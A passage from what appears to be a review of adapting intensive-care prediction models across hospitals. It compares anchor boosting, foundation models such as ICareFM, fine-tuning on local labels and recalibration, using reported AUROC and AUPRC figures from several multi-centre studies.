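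For creatinine, the penalty lowered the mean squared error of the boosted trees by about 1% in four databases and about 3% at the children's hospital. For kidney injury, it raised AUPRC by about 4% at the children's hospital and about 1% at some of the others. To judge whether such small gains matter, Londschien and colleagues counted how many local patients a local model would need to match the outside model. In the best cases, including eICU and Zigong with linear models, the penalty roughly doubled that number. At the children's hospital, where the gains were largest, fewer than 100 patients were enough with or without the penalty, so the improvement there was equivalent to very little local data.

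These gains depend on a good value of γ, which a hospital without labels cannot identify. Choosing γ by leaving out each training database in turn usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which is too small for the most dissimilar hospitals. One of the favourable core results also comes from an easier test than it seems, because the MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV patients were treated at the same Boston hospital in different years. Even so, the results are better than those of the five methods that Rockenschaub and colleagues compared with pooled training. Londschien and colleagues did not test gradient reversal, so the two approaches have not been compared directly.

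### How many local patients outside data is worth

A hospital with some labelled patients can refit the outside model. For a linear model, Londschien and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the outside model's weights. For boosted trees, they keep every split and update only the predicted values at the ends of the branches. If a branch's value is 0.4 from the outside data and 0.8 from the local data, and the old value gets a weight of 0.6, the new value is 0.56. A branch that no local patient reaches keeps its old value.

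They drew local samples of 25 patients and upwards, 20 times at each size, and compared the unchanged model, the refitted model and a purely local one. The best choice changed as the sample grew:

- With very few local patients, the unchanged outside model did best (the domain generalization regime).
- With more, refitting it did best (the domain adaptation regime).
- With many, a model trained only on local data did best (the data-rich regime).

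For five of the six core databases, a purely local model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the unchanged model. Refitting kept its advantage over local training for longer, until about 10,000 to 50,000 patients, when the outside data stopped helping. Londschien and colleagues plot the point at which refitting starts to help for each database and task, but give no typical figure. For the three unusual groups and the core database from Salzburg, a local model needed far fewer patients to match the unchanged one, and only about 100 for creatinine or lactate at the children's hospital.

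In Tranchellini and colleagues' experiments, alignment did best for sepsis with 8,000 to 32,000 stays, which is largely inside the refitting range. In Bohlen and colleagues' study, where the outside data came from a single hospital, a logistic regression did better without the outside data with as few as 500 local patients.

### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that is trained on many patients' records without outcome labels and then used as the starting point for many prediction tasks. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) trained one called ICareFM on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China. It learns from the timing of events in the records. They report that it beat conventional models and other foundation models, including at hospitals absent from its training data.

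Londschien and colleagues summarise ICareFM's scaling rule: quadrupling the outside data improves predictions about as much as doubling the local data. If 100,000 outside stays were worth 3,000 local patients, 400,000 would be worth about 6,000 and 1.6 million about 12,000. Each additional outside record therefore replaces less local data. ICareFM's performance at new hospitals was worth several thousand local patients. The figures for anchor boosting were similar, and it needs far less computing.

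A later evaluation suggests that adapting the model can improve its performance further. According to a talk announcement from CAIM (2026), a centre at the Medical University of Vienna, ICareFM was adapted in stages to a Stuttgart hospital and then outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays. Outside data stopped helping Londschien and colleagues' trees at a smaller number of stays. The announcement gives no scores and does not describe the local models, which would be easy to outperform if they were weak.

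Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) give fuller results in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*. They took a network pre-trained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and tested it on inpatients at a children's hospital in Toronto and at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data. The eight prediction tasks included death, a long stay, readmission and abnormal laboratory results. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the network's representations, using local labels. The table shows the average AUROC over the tasks.

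| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, local data only | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford network, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford network, further pre-trained on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Same kind of network, pre-trained only on local records | 0.899 | 0.848 |

Like gradient reversal, further pre-training needs records from the hospital but no outcome labels, and it added about 0.02 at each site. After further pre-training on 10% of Toronto's records or 40% of Boston's, the Stanford network did about as well as one pre-trained on all of that hospital's records.

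The pre-training data also mattered. A network pre-trained on the Toronto children averaged 0.782 in Boston, below the local trees. The local trees predicted long stays better than every foundation model at both hospitals, which fits the view that length of stay depends on how a hospital is run.

With only 128 labelled patients per task, half with the outcome and half without, the further pre-trained network matched trees trained on all the labels. But building a balanced sample can require checking the outcomes of many more patients. Only 0.6% of the Toronto patients died, so finding 64 deaths there takes about 11,000 admissions.

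Gains were smaller in other tests. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* used the same Stanford network to predict length of stay at an Italian hospital. The network explained 70.5% of the variation, compared with 68.5% for a model based on simple counts of clinical codes. The count-based model did better in some departments, including oncology and rehabilitation.

*SLICES* used hourly intensive care data to compare a network pre-trained on MIMIC-IV and fine-tuned on eICU with one trained from scratch on eICU. Pre-training raised AUPRC for death within 24 hours from 0.351 to 0.372 but lowered it for kidney injury from 0.554 to 0.532. When the databases were swapped, AUPRC for death within 24 hours was almost the same with and without pre-training. Both databases are large, which leaves little room for outside data to help. Consistent with this, *Towards Self-Supervised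 Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports that its pre-trained network helped most when there were fewer than 5,000 local patients.

In the 2024 benchmark by Burger and colleagues, boosted trees with hand-built summaries of each patient's history had the highest AUROC in 22 of 26 tests within a single database, ahead of four kinds of neural sequence network. Gradient reversal, as Ganin and colleagues designed it, needs an encoder trained by gradient descent, so it cannot simply be added to these trees.

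### Fine-tuning on local labels

Mutnuri, Stelfox and colleagues (2024), in *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction*, measured how the benefit of an outside model changes with the amount of local data. They trained networks on first-day summaries of patients from 15 intensive care units in Alberta, Canada, then fine-tuned them on between 1% and 100% of the Boston training patients in MIMIC-III. The fine-tuned networks outperformed local models in 45 of 56 comparisons, but in only three of eight at the 1% level (about 250 patients), where outside data should help most.

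With 1% of the Boston data, the fine-tuned network predicted death with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.674. The same network trained without the Alberta data (the local network) reached 0.664, and logistic regression reached 0.582. With 75% or more of the Boston data, the local network did better than the fine-tuned one. Logistic regression often had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned networks, so its lower balanced accuracy was probably due in large part to a poorly placed threshold, which is easy to adjust.

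Pardo and colleagues found much larger gains from adaptation. The table gives AUROCs for death in intensive care. All the retrained models used labels from the target database, and the figures for local training are medians over four or five runs.

| Target | Boston network, unchanged | Local training from scratch | Boston network, all weights retrained | Boston network, only last layers retrained |
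|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.963 | 0.974 | 0.926 |
| eICU | 0.834 | 0.950 | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| HiRID | 0.868 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.977 |

Most of the improvement came from the local labels, since local training alone was within 0.015 of the best result everywhere. The Boston weights mainly made training more reliable. Without them, one run in eICU scored 0.773 and one in HiRID scored 0.714 because the network failed to learn and gave nearly every patient the same risk. The Boston weights had no clear benefit for predicting discharge within 48 hours.

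### The jump at Amsterdam

A rise from 0.489 to 0.974 is large enough to suggest a problem in the data or the test. Pardo and colleagues attribute the low score to real differences between the hospitals, but several details suggest a different cause.

Other models transferred to Amsterdam without this kind of trouble. Pardo and colleagues cite another group's mortality model, which reached about 0.87 there without changes. Rockenschaub and colleagues' best model from a single outside database reached 0.825, and Ozyurt and colleagues' unadapted Boston network reached 0.709. Amsterdam's patients therefore do not seem too different for a model from elsewhere to work.

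The comparison also changed both the training and the input scaling. Retrained networks received inputs rescaled to the local averages and spreads, while the unchanged network received inputs on Boston's scale. When Pardo and colleagues kept the part of the Boston network that processes the time series, gave it rescaled inputs and retrained only the last layers, it scored 0.926, so the Boston network could evidently represent Amsterdam's patients well. Running the unchanged network on rescaled inputs would show how much of the failure came from scaling, and would need no outcome labels.

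The high scores partly reflect an easy test. The network's input was the last 48 hours of each stay, so it had to distinguish patients close to death from patients about to leave the unit. When Pardo and colleagues moved the window back by 24 hours, the adapted network's AUROC in Amsterdam fell to 0.906, and at 72 hours it fell to 0.772. Removing patients with stays in both the training and test sets left the score at 0.977, so this overlap does not explain the high scores.

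Most likely, an easy test raised the adapted model's score and mismatched inputs lowered the unchanged model's score. If so, 0.485 greatly overstates what fine-tuning usually recovers. The gains of about 0.12 in eICU and HiRID are a better guide, though they come from the same easy test.

### Recalibration

Recalibration is the cheapest use of local labels. Platt scaling, a common form, fits two numbers, a and b:

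new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

A positive b leaves the AUROC unchanged. Pardo and colleagues' adapted networks needed a b of about 3 to spread out their predicted risks. For Amsterdam, a was 1.74 and b was 2.78, which would turn a raw risk of 50% into 85%, 20% into 11%, and 10% into about 1%. Pardo and colleagues suggest fitting the correction on six to twelve months of local admissions and checking it every quarter. The hospital's own data staff can do this without access to the network's weights.

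Isotonic regression, another form, fits a step function that never decreases instead of a straight line. It never reverses the ranking of two patients, but it can give them the same risk, so the AUROC may change slightly.

*Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model* compared recalibration with retraining at 12 centres for a model that predicts in-hospital death among intensive care patients aged 65 and over. Before these updates, the AUROC was 0.804 to 0.864 in the United States and Austria, but 0.753 in South Korea and 0.698 in China. Recalibration improved the predicted risks across the centres, but recovering the lost ranking accuracy required retraining, which raised the AUROC by 0.066 in South Korea and 0.076 in China.

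Recalibration can also help when staff take measurements less often than in the model's training data. Pike deleted measurements from eICU records, which removed the benefit of using measurement timing and frequency as inputs. When half of the measurements remained, recalibrating on records with similar deletions restored that benefit. Retraining restored it even when only a quarter remained, but the retrained model did worse on complete records.

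Pike used 10,909 labelled patients to blend the predictions of a model that used timing and frequency with those of one that did not. The blend had a lower log loss than a single recalibrated model, by 0.003 on complete records and 0.009 when only a quarter of the measurements remained. A blend can reorder patients because the two models rank them differently.

### Use at the bedside

*Foundation Models Have Yet to Demonstrate Feasibility, Safety, or Effectiveness*, an overview from the University of Pennsylvania, notes that researchers have published hundreds of machine-learning models for critical care decisions, but only a handful have reached the bedside and fewer still have gone through rigorous trials. The main hospital studies of gradient reversal, by Purushotham, Ozyurt, Zhang and their colleagues, tested models on stored records and did not measure effects on care. The same is true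 of the studies of anchor regression and fine-tuning by Londschien, Mutnuri, Pardo and their colleagues.

High accuracy on stored records does not guarantee a useful warning. Pardo and colleagues designed a display that combines their mortality and discharge predictions to place each patient in one of four states, including "dead within 48 hours". Depending on the database, 54% to 85% of the patients who died would never have settled in that state, even though the mortality network ranked patients almost perfectly at the end of the stay. For the others, the warning would typically have come one to four hours before death. The display used uncorrected risks and fixed thresholds, and Pardo and colleagues have not yet tested whether recalibration would give staff more time.
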